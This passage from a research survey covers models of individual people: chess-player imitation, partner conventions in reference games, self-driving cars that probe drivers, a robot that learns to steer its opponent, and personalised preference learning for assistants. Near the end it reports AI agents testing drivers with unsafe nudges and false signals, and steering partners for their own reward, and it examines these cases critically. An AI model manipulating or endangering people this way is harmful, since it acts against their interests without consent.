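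The "newcomers" were also frequent players. The researchers hid most of their games to imitate a short record, then tested the predictions on games from the end of the same year. A real beginner with 20 games may resemble the prototypes less and change faster. The method also requires finding prototypes, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge could be difficult in fields without such long records.

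The matching network can also recognise people. From about 20 games, it picked the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89 per cent of the time. These candidates were the prototypes it was trained on, so the figure applies to people the observer already models well.

Tang and colleagues also tried the method on writing, with 100 prolific authors as prototypes for a language model. They tested it on 30 authors who had left little text. With about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from each, starting from similar prototypes improved predictions for 22 authors and worsened them for 8. The improvements were mostly small.

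### Whether matching moves captures a style

A model can match many of a player's moves and still misrepresent how that person plays. Suppose that in some type of position a player castles 60 per cent of the time and attacks 40 per cent of the time. A model that always castles matches 60 per cent of the moves. A model that chooses between the two at random in the player's own proportions matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent, although it describes the player's habits more accurately.

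Chess players disagree about whether style exists. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes one view, illustrated with the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, that style disappears as players get closer to always finding the best move. In the paper's survey, 92 per cent of participants said that style exists. The paper also distinguishes style, meaning broad categories such as "attacking" or "positional", from a player's identity. An observer could correctly label two players as attacking and still be unable to tell them apart.

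In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) propose a measure of style that doesn't depend on matching individual moves. They describe each move by the board before and after it, then compress this description to a point on a two-dimensional map. They divide the map into a 15 × 15 grid and calculate the share of a player's moves in each square. They then compare two such distributions using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

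They applied it to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Karpov, Fischer and Tal. For each, they fitted a new embedding in Maia-2 and left the rest of the network alone. They then added a limited search that looks ahead before choosing a move. These are the averages:

| Moves compared with the champion's training games | Moves matched (%) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 for players rated over 2000 | 45.0 | 0.159 |
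| Maia-2 fitted to the champion | 45.5 | 0.141 |
| Fitted, with search | 26.3 | 0.101 |
| The champion's own other games | – | 0.046 |

Fitting the embedding added only half a point of accuracy, and slightly reduced it for three of the 16 players. Search cut accuracy by 19 points, but brought the play closer to the champion's by the new measure. The castling example can't explain this, because all three models always played their top-ranked move.

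The measure does seem to distinguish individual players, even Karpov. A champion's own games never differed from one another by more than 0.069, while games by different champions always differed by at least 0.101. But the version with search had an average divergence of 0.101 from its champion, so it resembled him only about as closely as the two most similar champions resembled each other.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues have doubts about their result. Search and compression may both smooth out differences between maps, which would lower the divergence without making the play more faithful. Some of the difference between champions may also come from changes in opening theory over the century. They want to check the measure against others, such as opening preferences and blunder rates.

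The researchers compared the champions' games with one another, but they don't report how close each champion's model came to the other champions. A swap test like this would help, because if the search version of Tal's model were as close to Karpov as to Tal, the improvement would not be specific to Tal.

### Putting two models at the same board

In *Amadeus*, a September preprint, Hanna (2026) asks whether separate models of two people can reproduce what happens when those people meet. The players were eight of the world's best, including Magnus Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana. Hanna withheld all 1,609 games they had played against one another and modeled each player using only games against other opponents. The generic model used Maia-3's design. Hanna trained it from scratch and then adapted it to elite games, with the eight players' games removed.

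Hanna compared two ways of adapting the generic model to an individual player. The first replaces the player's rating embedding with a fitted list of 128 numbers, much as Sogliuzzo and colleagues do. The second takes the generic model's five most likely moves and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how well it suits the player's fitted style. In both cases, Stockfish then made poor moves less likely, which kept the standard of play high but blurred some differences between players.

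Hanna first tested each player's representation on all eight players' games against outsiders. With both methods, each player's own representation predicted that player's moves best. The gain over the generic model was tiny, equivalent to raising the average probability of the move played by less than 1 per cent of its value. The test was also slightly too easy, because Hanna had used the same games to decide when to stop training.

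With the first method, another player's representation was still slightly better on average than the generic model, so it must have contained something that the eight players had in common. The second method separated the players more sharply, and with it another player's representation was worse than the generic model.

Hanna then had the models play 10,000 games for each of the 28 pairs and compared these games with the withheld ones, both by result (win, draw or loss) and by family of openings, such as the Sicilian Defence. Each comparison used the *total variation distance*, the share of games that would have to change category for the two sets of proportions to match.

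| Method | Results, generic | Results, individual | Openings, generic | Openings, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted embedding | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.554 | 0.537 |
| Re-weighted moves | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.555 | 0.437 |
| Both combined | 0.163 | 0.152 | 0.554 | 0.444 |

The fitted embedding brought the results somewhat closer to reality, improving them for 22 of the 28 pairs, but brought the openings only a little closer. Re-weighting moves did not improve the results but brought the openings much closer, with an improvement for 27 pairs. Combining the two methods kept most of both gains, but Hanna added the combination after seeing how the first two performed, so it counts as exploratory.

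To test whether it mattered which model was matched to which player, Hanna assigned the eight models to the eight names in all 40,320 possible ways. For openings with re-weighted moves, the correct assignment was the best, and the average distance across all assignments was 0.580, which is worse than the generic model's. For results with the fitted embedding, the correct assignment ranked 143rd. The average distance was 0.156, so more than half of the improvement over the generic model remained when the models had the wrong names.

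There are only 25 to 131 withheld games for each pair, so even a perfect model would appear to be some distance from them. Hanna estimated this effect by drawing equally small samples from the models' own games. For openings, samples from the generic model were 0.38 away from it, while samples from the individual models were 0.32 away from the models that produced them. This difference of 0.06 is about half the improvement from re-weighting, so the true improvement may be smaller than it looks. The test with swapped names is more convincing because it compares individual models with one another.

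The models therefore mainly recovered each player's choice of openings, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues deliberately excluded. The models missed much of the rest, and they never resigned or agreed to a draw. Hanna can't tell whether the remaining gap comes from imperfect models of the individuals or from something specific to the pair, such as how one player treats a particular rival. Better individual models and more games per pair could help settle this. If the gap persisted, part of how two people play each other would be impossible to learn by watching them separately.

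## Partners who meet again and adapt

Two people who meet repeatedly adapt to each other, and researchers can observe this in how they talk. In a *reference game*, a speaker describes one of several pictures and a listener has to pick it out. The pictures are often tangrams, abstract figures with no agreed names. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a speaker who first says "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, just says "martini".

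Someone who missed the earlier rounds often can't follow the short names. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds in a 1992 experiment, speakers went back to long descriptions and then developed short names with the new partner. Studying the first listener beforehand would not have revealed what they understood by "martini", because that understanding came from the speaker's descriptions.

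### Beliefs about one partner and about everyone

In Hawkins and colleagues' model, each player is an observer who learns what words mean to the other. The symbol φ_k stands for the meanings that partner k attaches to words. Θ stands for how such meanings are spread across the community, including how much people differ. After a series of rounds D_k with this partner, the player's beliefs are

P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) × P(φ_k | Θ) × P(Θ)

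where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(D_k | φ_k) measures how well a set of meanings explains what the partner did, P(φ_k | Θ) how common such meanings are in the community, and P(Θ) what the player believed about the community at the start. This is partial pooling again, with φ_k as the agent-specific model and Θ as the population prior. Each round updates both, but one partner's words are weak evidence about everyone else's. The model also gives recent rounds more weight, so the effect of an early misunderstanding fades.

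Early descriptions are long because the speaker is unsure how the listener will understand each word. Suppose there are two pictures, and the speaker thinks "dancer" and "kicking" each have a 55 per cent chance of pointing the listener to the right one. "Dancer" alone would make the listener think of the wrong picture 45 per cent of the time. With both words, this happens only if the listener misreads both, which has a probability of about 20 per cent. About half the time the words conflict and the listener has to guess. The listener picks the right picture 55 per cent of the time with one word or two, but in the model a confident mistake is much worse than a guess, so the second word is worth the effort. After a few successes, the speaker is sure enough of "dancer" to drop "kicking".

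When both partners learn, they can also misunderstand each other again. Suppose the speaker says "dancer" for picture A and the listener picks B. The speaker learns that the listener uses the word for B, while the listener learns that the speaker uses it for A. If both adapt fully, the speaker will say "dancer" for B next time and the listener will pick A. Simulated pairs that started with such an error still reached agreement, but what they agreed on depended on their later choices.

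### What happens when the partner changes

Hawkins and colleagues tested the model on 92 people in groups of four. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three in turn. The same four tangrams came up four times each with every partner. The players typed to each other, swapped roles regularly and learned after each round whether the listener had chosen correctly.

In one rival model, the speaker pools everything and keeps one vocabulary for all partners, while in the other, the speaker pools nothing and learns a separate vocabulary for each. The percentages for people are based on the assumption that the researchers measured length in natural logarithms.

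| Speaker | With the same partner | At a switch | First descriptions for later partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools everything | shorter | stay short | stay short |
| Pools nothing | shorter | return to full length | as long as for the first partner |
| Pools partially | shorter | longer again | gradually shorter |
| People in the experiment | 17% shorter per repetition | about 54% longer | about 18% shorter per partner |

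*Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) reports listeners' accuracy in the same experiment. The odds of a correct choice roughly doubled with each repetition and fell by about four-fifths when partners switched, though that drop was only just statistically significant. The odds in the first rounds with each partner rose by about three-quarters from one partner to the next.

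Practice could explain part of this. A speaker who applies nothing learned about one partner to the next, but gets better at describing tangrams, would also give shorter first descriptions to later partners. The study's best evidence against this explanation is that people in the same group increasingly used the same words even when they were not playing together, while different groups settled on different words.

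However, the later partners already had some experience with these words. By the last switch, each person's new partner had played with both of that person's earlier partners. The experiment therefore shows how people generalise within a small community, but not how well they would do with someone from outside it.

A pair's conventions also depend on the task. In another experiment in *From partners to populations*, pairs used made-up words to identify coloured shapes. Pairs that had to tell very similar shapes apart gave their words narrower meanings than pairs that didn't. What an observer learns about a partner in one task may therefore partly reflect the task.

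### Separating the task from the partner

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built a program that tries to separate what a task requires from the habits of a particular partner. In one task, two players each choose one of four buttons without talking, and they score a point if they choose the same good button. If there is only one good button, any sensible partner will choose it. If there are two, the right choice depends on the partner's habits.

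The program has a *task module*, which it uses with everyone, and a *partner module* for each partner. Each module gives a probability for every action. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose buttons 2 and 4 are good, and this partner usually chooses button 2:

| | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Button 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
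| Task module | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Partner module | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Program's choice | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

For a new partner, the program keeps the task module and starts a fresh partner module. If that module gives all four buttons the same probability, the program chooses between buttons 2 and 4 at random and avoids the bad ones. Both modules then continue to learn.

Many pairs of modules would produce the same choices, so the task module could absorb one partner's habits. To prevent this, Shih and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the task module towards the average of the program's best responses to all its training partners. If half the partners prefer one good button and half prefer the other, that average gives each button a probability of 0.5.

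The plan for new tasks relies on partners keeping their habits, so the researchers first checked whether people do this by having 23 pairs play the button game. Each pair had five tries at three situations and then moved on to three new ones. On the first try, pairs coordinated much better when they had already practised the combination of two good buttons than when it was new.

With new partners, the program generally learned faster with the penalty than without it. It also generally did better than a single network trained with all the partners, and better than a meta-learning method. The tests used the button game, a block-placing game and a small version of the card game Hanabi. Most of the partners were simulated, but in one test the researchers built them from choices people had made in their study.

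To prepare for a new task, the program retrained its task module with half of its old partners, leaving their partner modules unchanged. It then played with the other half without further practice. It did better than the version without the penalty in both games the researchers tried, the button game and the block game. However, the researchers had programmed these partners to keep their habits, so the result shows how much the program gains when habits carry over.

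The simulated partners also didn't adapt to the program. Shih and colleagues' theory assumes that a partner's choice in one situation gives no information about that partner's choice in another. A person who always takes the leftmost good button breaks this assumption, and an observer who noticed the pattern could learn that person's habits faster.

### A car that tests the driver next to it

On a motorway, an observer may have only seconds to learn about a driver. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) simulated lane changes and found that a planner that knew every driver's intentions and aggressiveness did significantly better than one that assumed all drivers were the same. The difference is an upper limit on what a car could gain by learning about individual drivers in that setting.

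In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) have the car act to learn a human driver's state, whereas most methods rely on passive observation. For example, the car may nudge towards the driver's lane to test how she drives.

The car needs a model of how each kind of driver would react. A poster for the same group's work, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, models these reactions with a Boltzmann-like rule.

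Here is an example with invented numbers. The car starts out 80 per cent sure that the driver beside it is attentive. If it nudges towards her lane, an attentive driver values braking 2 points above keeping her speed, so she brakes 88 per cent of the time. A distracted driver has barely noticed the car and values keeping her speed by 2 points more, so she brakes 12 per cent of the time. If the driver brakes, Bayes' rule gives

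P(attentive | brakes) = (0.8 × 0.88) / (0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12) ≈ 0.97

| What the car does | What the driver does | Probability if attentive | Probability if distracted | Car's new belief that she is attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | Keeps her speed | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Nudges | Brakes | 88% | 12% | 97% |
| Nudges | Keeps her speed | 12% | 88% | 35% |

The car learns nothing here by watching from its own lane, because both kinds of driver behave the same. If it had to guess the driver's state, it would be right 80 per cent of the time without the nudge and 88 per cent of the time with it. A tiny movement or a violent swerve would not help the car tell the drivers apart, because both kinds would ignore the first and both might brake for the second.

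Sadigh and colleagues report that active information gathering significantly outperformed passive estimation in simulation and in a user study. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also found that active probing had an advantage over passive learning in simulated driving, where the car used what it learned to improve the human driver's experience and the overall result. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends the approach from individuals to groups.

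A driving style can be a lasting idiosyncrasy, but distraction may be over in a minute, so a car that meets the same driver tomorrow should not assume that she is still distracted. Nudging the driver can also change how attentive she is. If she ignores two nudges in a row, the calculated probability that she is attentive falls to 7 per cent. This assumes that the first nudge didn't affect her attention, but it may have startled her into paying attention. *Active Probing* treats the human driver as unchanging and suggests learning how she adapts as a next step. Amin and colleagues' observer could choose tasks to find a person's θ without this problem, because they assumed that θ never changes.

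### Predicting how a partner will have changed

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, consider a driver who often meets the same self-driving car. The first time the car brakes, she brakes too. If it had no apparent reason to brake, she may overtake it at once the next time they meet. A model of her based on the first meeting would then be wrong at the second, because the car's own behaviour changed how she responds to it.

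Xie and colleagues assume that a partner follows one strategy throughout a meeting and may change it before the next. They summarise the strategy in eight numbers, called z. Their program, LILI, has three parts:

1. An *encoder* takes the robot's record of the last meeting and predicts z for the coming one.
2. A *decoder* uses z to predict what the robot will experience in that coming meeting, including its rewards. Nobody tells the program what the partner's strategy really was. Training adjusts both networks until z is useful for these predictions.
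3. A *policy* chooses the robot's actions using the current situation and z.

Unlike ToMnet's embedding, which ignores the order of past episodes, LILI's encoder learns how one meeting leads to the next.

The researchers tested LILI on a real air-hockey table with two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had made its last block. The blocker didn't know where the striker would aim, and saw only how far the puck had travelled along the table.

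| Blocker | Shots blocked |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 18% |
| Learns without a model of the striker | 44% |
| LILI | 91% |

The figures for the two learning blockers come from the last 100 shots of training. The blocker without a model of the striker had learned to guard one half of the table.

LILI also learned to steer the striker without being programmed to. The researchers gave the blocker a bonus for blocking shots on the left and trained it to maximise its total reward over many meetings. Where it blocked one shot affected where the next one went, so it could get more reward by planning ahead. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so it could aim left at most 50 per cent of the time. It ended up doing so 41 per cent of the time, which is close to that maximum. Against a version of LILI that considered only the current shot, the striker aimed left, middle and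 right about equally often. Steering raised the average reward per shot from 1.0 to 1.15.

In a simulation, a robot using LILI had to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved one way around the circle if the robot finished inside the circle and the other way if it finished outside. The robot learned to alternate between finishing inside and outside, which kept the target close to its starting point.

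Xie and colleagues also tested the robot against one expert human, who practised for ten minutes and then took 40 shots at each of two blockers. The blocker without a model stopped 18, and the version of LILI without steering stopped 29. The human had agreed to aim away from the last block, so the shots were less precise but the strategy wasn't new. LILI had learned how one particular striker changes, so an opponent who kept aiming at a spot where they had just scored would probably have misled it.

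The full version, with steering, worked against the robot but was too fragile to play against people. It had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which often failed when a human's shot was slightly off. The researchers had planned a study with at least ten people, but pandemic restrictions limited their time in the lab. They suggest training against a less precise robot and then fine-tuning on human play.

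### People who plan around the observer

A person can also form a model of the observer and act on it. Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, sort user models by how much planning they attribute to the user. They group IRL with ToMnet because both model an agent that plans in a world that doesn't learn about the agent. A more demanding model allows for a user who knows that the system is adapting and takes this into account when planning.

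They tested such a model in a game like Twenty Questions. A person thinks of a word, and the program asks whether other words are relevant to it. Suppose the word is "violin" and the program asks about "orchestra". The honest answer is yes, but a player who expects a yes to lead to questions about trumpets may say no. A program that takes every answer literally would conclude that "orchestra" is irrelevant to the word.

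Ten people played the game for 20 words with each of two programs. One program treated their answers as literal, and the other treated them as attempts to steer its next question. People did better with the second program, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. The result supports modelling users as planners in general, but it doesn't show how much individuals differ in how far they plan ahead.

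### Inferring what each member of a team wants

If teammates act on what they believe about each other, an observer has to consider those beliefs when inferring what each of them wants. Someone who ignores a colleague's call for help may not care, or may think the colleague calls without good reason.

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) describes a method called MIRL-ToM. The observer first supplies a list of possible reward functions, or profiles. A program then uses Bayes' rule to work out how each teammate's beliefs about the other's profile might have changed as they watched each other. Finally, it runs ordinary IRL on one teammate at a time, simulating the other according to those beliefs.

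Wu and colleagues tested this on two simulated agents, a medic and an explorer, who search a small grid for victims. Only the medic can treat victims or call for help, and both must be present to evacuate anyone. The observer had 16 runs of 25 steps. In these runs, each agent knew the other's goals from the start, but MIRL-ToM did not know this. These are the reward weights it inferred for the explorer under different assumptions about what the explorer believed:

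| Assumed belief about the medic | Going to a medic who calls | Searching | Evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Knows the medic's real goals | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Unsure: real goals, opposite goals or none | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Unsure: no goals, only medical goals or only social ones | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The explorer's estimated willingness to help ranged from almost nothing to more than half of the total weight, depending on what the observer assumed, although the behaviour was the same each time. Even the correct assumption gave a poor estimate. When the observer assumed that each agent believed the other had opposite goals, the inference never converged.

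The inferred rewards reproduced the agents' behaviour much better than they matched the true weights. To compare behaviour, the researchers added up the differences in measures such as how often an agent searched. For the explorer, the total was between 1.3 and 3.1. Repeating the simulation with the true rewards gave a difference of 2.3 by chance alone, and opposite rewards gave 14.8. The medic's behaviour was somewhat less close to the original. Wu and colleagues say their method can recover the rewards, but these results support that claim only in the looser sense that the inferred rewards lead to similar behaviour.

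In a second test, the agents were strangers. Each started out unsure whether the other had its real goals, opposite goals or none, and learned more as they worked. The behaviour produced by the inferred rewards differed from the original by about 2.6 for each agent, close to the chance differences in the first test. This is encouraging for observers of newly formed teams, but the strangers used the same kind of Bayesian reasoning that the method assumes, and it has not been tried on people yet. Wu and colleagues also found that the choice of profiles was critical. They suggest adding the inferred rewards to the profiles and repeating the process until the results stop changing.

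### When testing or steering someone is objectionable

The speakers in the reference games also influence their partners, but few people would object, because both players want the listener to find the picture and either can ask what a word means. A driver has no shared goal like this with a car that nudges towards her lane, and she can't ask what the move means.

The nudge also puts her at risk so that the car can learn. In the example, a distracted driver keeps her speed 88 per cent of the time, so the test is most dangerous for the drivers it is meant to identify. One reply is that ignorance is dangerous too, because a car that mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one may later pull out in front of her. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* adds that cars designed only to stay out of the way are physically safe but behave defensively and opaquely. These replies justify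 a nudge only if it remains safe when she doesn't react at all, even if one that relies on her braking would reveal more.

She hasn't agreed to the test either, unlike the people who signed up for the experiments. A car that edges towards a gap only to see what happens is also sending a false signal. Human drivers constantly edge towards gaps to see who will let them in, which could be used to defend the test, but they want the gap, and others can tell that from their movement. If many cars sent false signals, people might stop reacting to real ones, just as Xie and colleagues' imagined driver stops braking for a car that has slowed for no reason.

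Another problem is that steering can work against the partner's interests. Xie and colleagues write that their robot "manipulates" the striker, which is fair in air hockey. Their driving example is harder to judge, because a self-driving car gains a speeding driver's trust so that she will follow it, then gradually slows her down near roadworks. Slower traffic protects her and the workers, and she might well agree to it if asked. However, LILI never infers what the other driver wants, and it maximises only its own reward. If its designers rewarded it for delaying a competitor's van, it would gain the van driver's trust in the same way.

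Including the other driver's preferences in the car's objective would help, but the car would have to infer them from behaviour it is already influencing. It could teach her to follow and then conclude that she likes following. To guard against this, the car could stop trying to influence her in some of their meetings and check whether she still follows.

Another safeguard is to ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. A driver may be happy to stay behind the car ahead once she learns that it is slowing her down because of roadworks, but a striker who learns that the blocker wants shots on the left has good reason to shoot right. This test doesn't settle every case, since a driver boxed in by traffic may know what the car is doing and still be unable to refuse.

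## Assistants that learn one user's preferences

Unlike a car on the motorway, an AI assistant can ask its user what she prefers. Usually it shows her two answers and she picks the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect many such choices, fit a reward function that explains them, and train the assistant to produce answers with a high reward.

Fitting this reward is much like IRL. Picking an answer is an action, and the observer looks for the reward function under which the recorded actions are most probable. The usual model of choice is the *Bradley-Terry formula*, which gives the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B:

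P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the reward of an answer. This is the Boltzmann formula with two actions and β = 1. Only the difference between the rewards affects the choice, so rewards of 100 and 50 explain it as well as rewards of 50 and 0. Inference is easier than in most IRL because picking an answer ends the task, so the observer has no plan to reconstruct. But the formula still treats every choice as a slightly noisy sign of what the person wants.

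### Two opposite tastes and one reward

Suppose Ana gives detailed answers a reward of 2 and short ones 0, while Ben does the reverse. Ana picks the detailed answer 88 per cent of the time and Ben picks it 12 per cent of the time. If the observer pools an equal number of choices from each, detailed answers are chosen half the time. A single reward function fitted to this data gives both kinds of answer the same reward, as if neither person had a preference. An assistant trained on this reward would not learn to give Ana detailed answers or Ben short ones.

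If eight users in ten are like Ana, users choose detailed answers 73 per cent of the time, and the fitted reward is about 1 higher for them. The assistant then learns to give everyone detailed answers, including Ben. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a shared reward averaged the users' tastes and, when there was a clear majority, ignored the minority.

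### Inferring a user from a few choices

Suppose the observer knows Ana's and Ben's rewards, and half of all users are like Ana and half are like Ben. If a new user picks a detailed answer, the probability that she is like Ana rises from 50 to 88 per cent. A second detailed choice raises it to 98 per cent. Poddar and colleagues' method, *variational preference learning* (VPL), makes this kind of inference without anyone listing the types beforehand.

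1. A language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder network reads several of one user's choices and produces a probability distribution over a *latent user vector*, z. This works like an agent embedding, except that the spread of the distribution also shows how unsure the encoder is about the user.
3. A reward network takes an answer together with a z drawn from this distribution, and computes the answer's reward for that user. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two such rewards into a prediction.
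4. Training adjusts both networks until z helps to predict the same user's other choices. A penalty for moving z away from a fixed prior keeps the encoder from reading too much into a few choices.

Developers need to know which choices came from the same person, but nothing else about that person.

The observer can also use its uncertainty about z to decide what to ask. If everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, asking about that pair won't help the observer tell Ana from Ben. In simulated control tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

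Poddar and colleagues tested VPL's predictions on simulated users. Two of these ranked four kinds of pet, agreeing on the best and worst but not on the middle two. Others judged answers by a single criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. These are the percentages of choices predicted correctly with GPT-2, a small language model:

| Simulated users | Choices seen per user | Shared reward | VPL |
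|---|---|---|---|
| Two pet rankings, all comparisons | 1–4 | 94.9 | 100 |
| Two pet rankings, only where the users disagree | 1–4 | 63.3 | 100 |
| Two criteria for answers | 2–8 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Four criteria for answers | 2–8 | 53.5 | 61.5 |

Overall accuracy can hide the problem. In the first row, the shared reward looks good only because the two users mostly agree. For the last two rows, the researchers removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, which makes personalising look as useful as possible.

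VPL tolerated some inconsistency in users' choices. It still beat the shared reward when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices that the encoder read. When they reversed half, the choices carried no information, and VPL did about as well as the shared reward. However, every test user followed one of the two or four rules in the training data, so VPL only had to recognise a familiar type of user.

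### Shared components and a good starting point

VPL uses one reward network for everyone and changes its input. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead give each user a few weights of their own. In their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), the reward of an answer is

r = w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂

where φ₁ and φ₂ score the answer on two components that all users share, and the weights w₁ and w₂ belong to one user. Training learns the components and also the weights from which every user starts. As in Xu and colleagues' method, but with people instead of tasks, it looks for a starting point from which one small adjustment is enough. It adjusts the weights to a tenth of each user's training choices and tests them on the rest. Users whose choices it predicts badly count for more. For a new user, the program keeps the components and takes one or a few gradient steps from the starting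 weights.

Suppose the components were detail and friendliness (in practice they have no labels), and a new user's weight for each starts at 0.5. She compares two answers, A and B. A has 2 more units of detail but 1 unit less friendliness, so it scores 0.5 higher, and the predicted chance that she will pick it is 62 per cent. She picks A. With a step size of 0.5, her weight for detail rises to 0.88 and her weight for friendliness falls to 0.31. The predicted chance that she would pick A again is now 81 per cent.

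Cai, Li and colleagues tested MRM on choices by real people. PRISM records people's preferences among language models' replies in conversation, and 1,287 of its users had enough data, with about six conversations each. Reddit TLDR contains judgements of summaries by 40 people. In both, half the users took part in training and the other half were held out. About three conversations from each held-out PRISM user, or 50 comparisons from each held-out Reddit user, were available for adapting the model. Training users on Reddit supplied 100 comparisons each. These are the percentages of test choices predicted correctly:

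| Method | PRISM, seen users | PRISM, unseen users | Reddit, seen users | Reddit, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| One shared reward, trained on these data | 64.3 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Shared components, weights learned without MRM's starting point | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| MRM | 64.8 | 64.9 | 68.7 | 69.0 |

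For unseen users, MRM was more accurate than a single shared reward by 0.7 percentage points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit. VPL, which had been perfect on the simulated pet lovers, was no better than the shared reward. With a newer underlying model, MRM's accuracy for unseen users rose to 65.2 per cent on PRISM and 69.6 per cent on Reddit. Most of its rivals used the older model, so comparing them with these figures exaggerates the benefit of the method.

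Accuracy was almost the same for seen and unseen users. Cai, Li and colleagues suggest that existing methods struggle to learn much about anyone from so little data, although the result could also mean that the methods generalise well. In chess, fine-tuning a model to an individual player helped only when there were thousands of that player's games to train on.

The averages also obscure how badly MRM predicts some users' choices. For the worst-predicted tenth of unseen PRISM users, it got only 37.9 per cent of choices right, which is worse than guessing. Some of these low scores were probably due to chance, since each user had only a few test conversations. Giving hard-to-predict users more weight in training raised the figure only slightly, from 37.2 per cent.

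### Reading preferences from examples

An observer can also leave the network completely unchanged and put the user's past choices into its input, much as Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the session so far. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simple network that works in this way:

1. It describes each past comparison by the difference between the two answers' features, and records the choice as +1 or −1.
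2. It multiplies each difference by the choice and averages the results.
3. It applies fixed weights, learned from other people, to turn this average into an estimate of the user's reward.
4. It uses the estimate to predict the user's next choice.

Sun and colleagues prove that this network can stay wrong about some people however many examples it sees. Suppose the answers differ in only one feature, by one unit each time, and everyone in the training data values that feature at 1. They pick the answer that has it 73 per cent of the time, so the average in the second step is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The network learns to multiply by about 2.16 to get back to 1. Someone who values the feature four times as much can't pick it four times as often, so the same multiplication underestimates her:

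| True value | How often she picks it | Estimate from choices | Average decision time | Estimate from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.6 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.1 | 0.12 | 4 |

The last two columns show Sun and colleagues' remedy. They assume that a person gathers noisy evidence until it tips far enough towards one answer, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. In this model, half the average choice divided by the average time is exactly the strength of the preference. (The times are in the model's own units.)

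Their claim that adapting to unfamiliar people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible goes further than their proof, which concerns this simple network. In the example, an observer who knew the Bradley-Terry formula could work out the true values from the second column. In their experiments, though, GPT-2 also adapted poorly from choices alone. It correctly predicted 92.5 per cent of choices by simulated people like those in its training data but only 69.4 per cent of choices by unfamiliar ones. With decision times, the figures were 90.5 and 87.5 per cent.

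They also used recordings of 42 real people, each of whom made between 60 and 200 choices between two pairs of foods. The participants would get one food at random from the pair they picked, and they had rated every food beforehand. GPT-2 therefore had to learn how people combined their ratings, not which foods they liked. These are the percentages of choices predicted for unfamiliar people:

| Examples in the input | Choices only | Choices and times |
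|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| 8 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| 16 | 63.1 | 70.5 |

The researchers grouped a few participants and treated them as one new type of person, so these results aren't quite about individuals. The theory also averages decision times over people with the same reward, and one person's times would be noisier. Decision times may also be less informative when users choose between an assistant's answers, since a user who takes a minute to choose may have spent most of it reading. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that decision times can be hard to measure reliably.

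### Asking first and accepting corrections

All three methods treat a user's examples as evidence of a single, unchanging taste. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, designed an assistant for people who change their minds. Their framework, PAHF, stores what it learns as short written notes, with a separate set for each user, and repeats three steps:

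1. Before acting, the assistant looks for relevant notes. If the request is ambiguous and it finds none, it asks the user and saves the answer.
2. It acts on the request, using the notes and any answer it has just received.
3. If the user corrects it, a language model checks whether the correction contains a lasting preference. If so, the assistant rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one.

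For example, Kate asks for her favourite drink. The assistant has no notes about her, so it asks and learns that she likes Coke. The next day she is sleepy and it brings her a Coke, but she says she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, and she says she now prefers coffee. Asking could prevent a mistake only on the first day, when the assistant would otherwise have had to guess. On the later days its notes already contained an answer, so it had no reason to ask.

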